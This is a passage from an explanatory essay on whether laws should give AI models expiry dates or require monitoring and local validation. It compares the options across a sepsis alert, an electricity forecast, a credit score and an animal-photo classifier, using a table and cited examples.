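The main problem is that it is easier for a law to require monitoring than to ensure that the monitoring is good. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found relatively little evidence or guidance on how to monitor performance in practice. Regulators also have to check whether the monitoring is running and whether anyone acts on the results, whereas they can spot a missed expiry date from the calendar.

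### A date only where monitoring can't do the job

A narrower law would set an expiry date only for models that nobody monitors or whose outcomes arrive late. This would spare operators with good monitoring an extra test and give others a reason to start monitoring. The law would need to define adequate monitoring, such as a record of recent outcomes, error limits and responses to alarms. Otherwise an operator could avoid the expiry date by setting up monitoring and ignoring the results.

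The two groups of models need different dates. An unmonitored model with prompt outcomes can be tested properly after a year. That is too early to test a credit model that predicts default within a year, because hardly any loans made with the model would have a known outcome. After 18 months, a lender that makes 1,000 loans a month would know the outcomes of about 6,000 loans. A later date can therefore give a more useful test, although the lender would have to watch early missed payments in the meantime.

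### Four cases

The table applies each option to a sepsis alert, an electricity forecast, a credit score and a program that identifies animals in photographs.

| | Hospital alert | Electricity forecast | Credit score | Animal-photo classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When outcomes are known | Within days, but treatment alters them | Within a day or so | After a year, and never for rejected applicants | As soon as someone looks at the photo |
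| Likely substitute | Staff judgement | A simple forecast with expert corrections | Manual review or stricter lending rules | Sorting by hand |
| Mandatory yearly date | Useful where nobody monitors | Adds almost nothing | Too early for a full test | Not worth the cost |
| Recurring local validation | Best option | Suppliers can compare forecasts with local demand daily | Useful for each lender, but slow | Useful for new cameras or places |
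| National re-examination | Could find gross failures, but not local calibration errors | Adds almost nothing | Can't reproduce each lender's applicants | Works well, but hardly necessary |
| Monitoring duty | Useful between local tests | Suppliers already have good reason to do it | Limited to early signs of default | Not worth the cost |
| Date only without monitoring or with late outcomes | Applies to hospitals without monitoring | Doesn't apply | Applies, after about 18 months | Needs an exemption for low-stakes uses |

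Testing a model before use can matter more than giving it an expiry date. Mashar and colleagues mention that the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial hospital alert, missed two thirds of the sepsis cases it was supposed to predict. If a model performs that poorly at a hospital from the start, a one-year expiry date allows it to be used for a year before anyone has to test it. A trial in silent mode could reveal the problem before doctors relied on the alert. Youssef and colleagues report that the developer later announced it would adjust the model to each hospital's patients.

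The electricity supplier needs little legal pressure to fix a bad forecast, because it learns true demand almost at once and pays for much of the error itself. Mandatory expiry during a lockdown would even have done harm, by taking away a model that experts could still correct by hand.

Credit scores are harder to check because the lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Suppose self-employed applicants have become safer borrowers, but an old model still rejects most of them. The lender sees defaults only among people it accepted, so the model could pass both monitoring and revalidation. The lender could detect the change by accepting a small random sample of applicants just below its threshold and tracking their repayments. A law that required retesting without this kind of evidence would do little for wrongly rejected applicants, who have the most to gain from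 a better model.

VentureBeat's *Could expiration dates for AI systems help prevent bias* contrasts models that detect fraud or recommend videos with one that distinguishes cats from dogs, which probably doesn't need to adapt as quickly. Cats will look much the same in ten years, and someone sorting holiday photos can easily correct a mistake. Unless it exempted low-stakes uses, a law that set an expiry date for every unmonitored model would still cover this classifier. The classifier would need more care if conservationists used it to count a rare species. New cameras could change the lighting and background enough to cause errors, so checking it at each new site would be more useful than retesting it every year.
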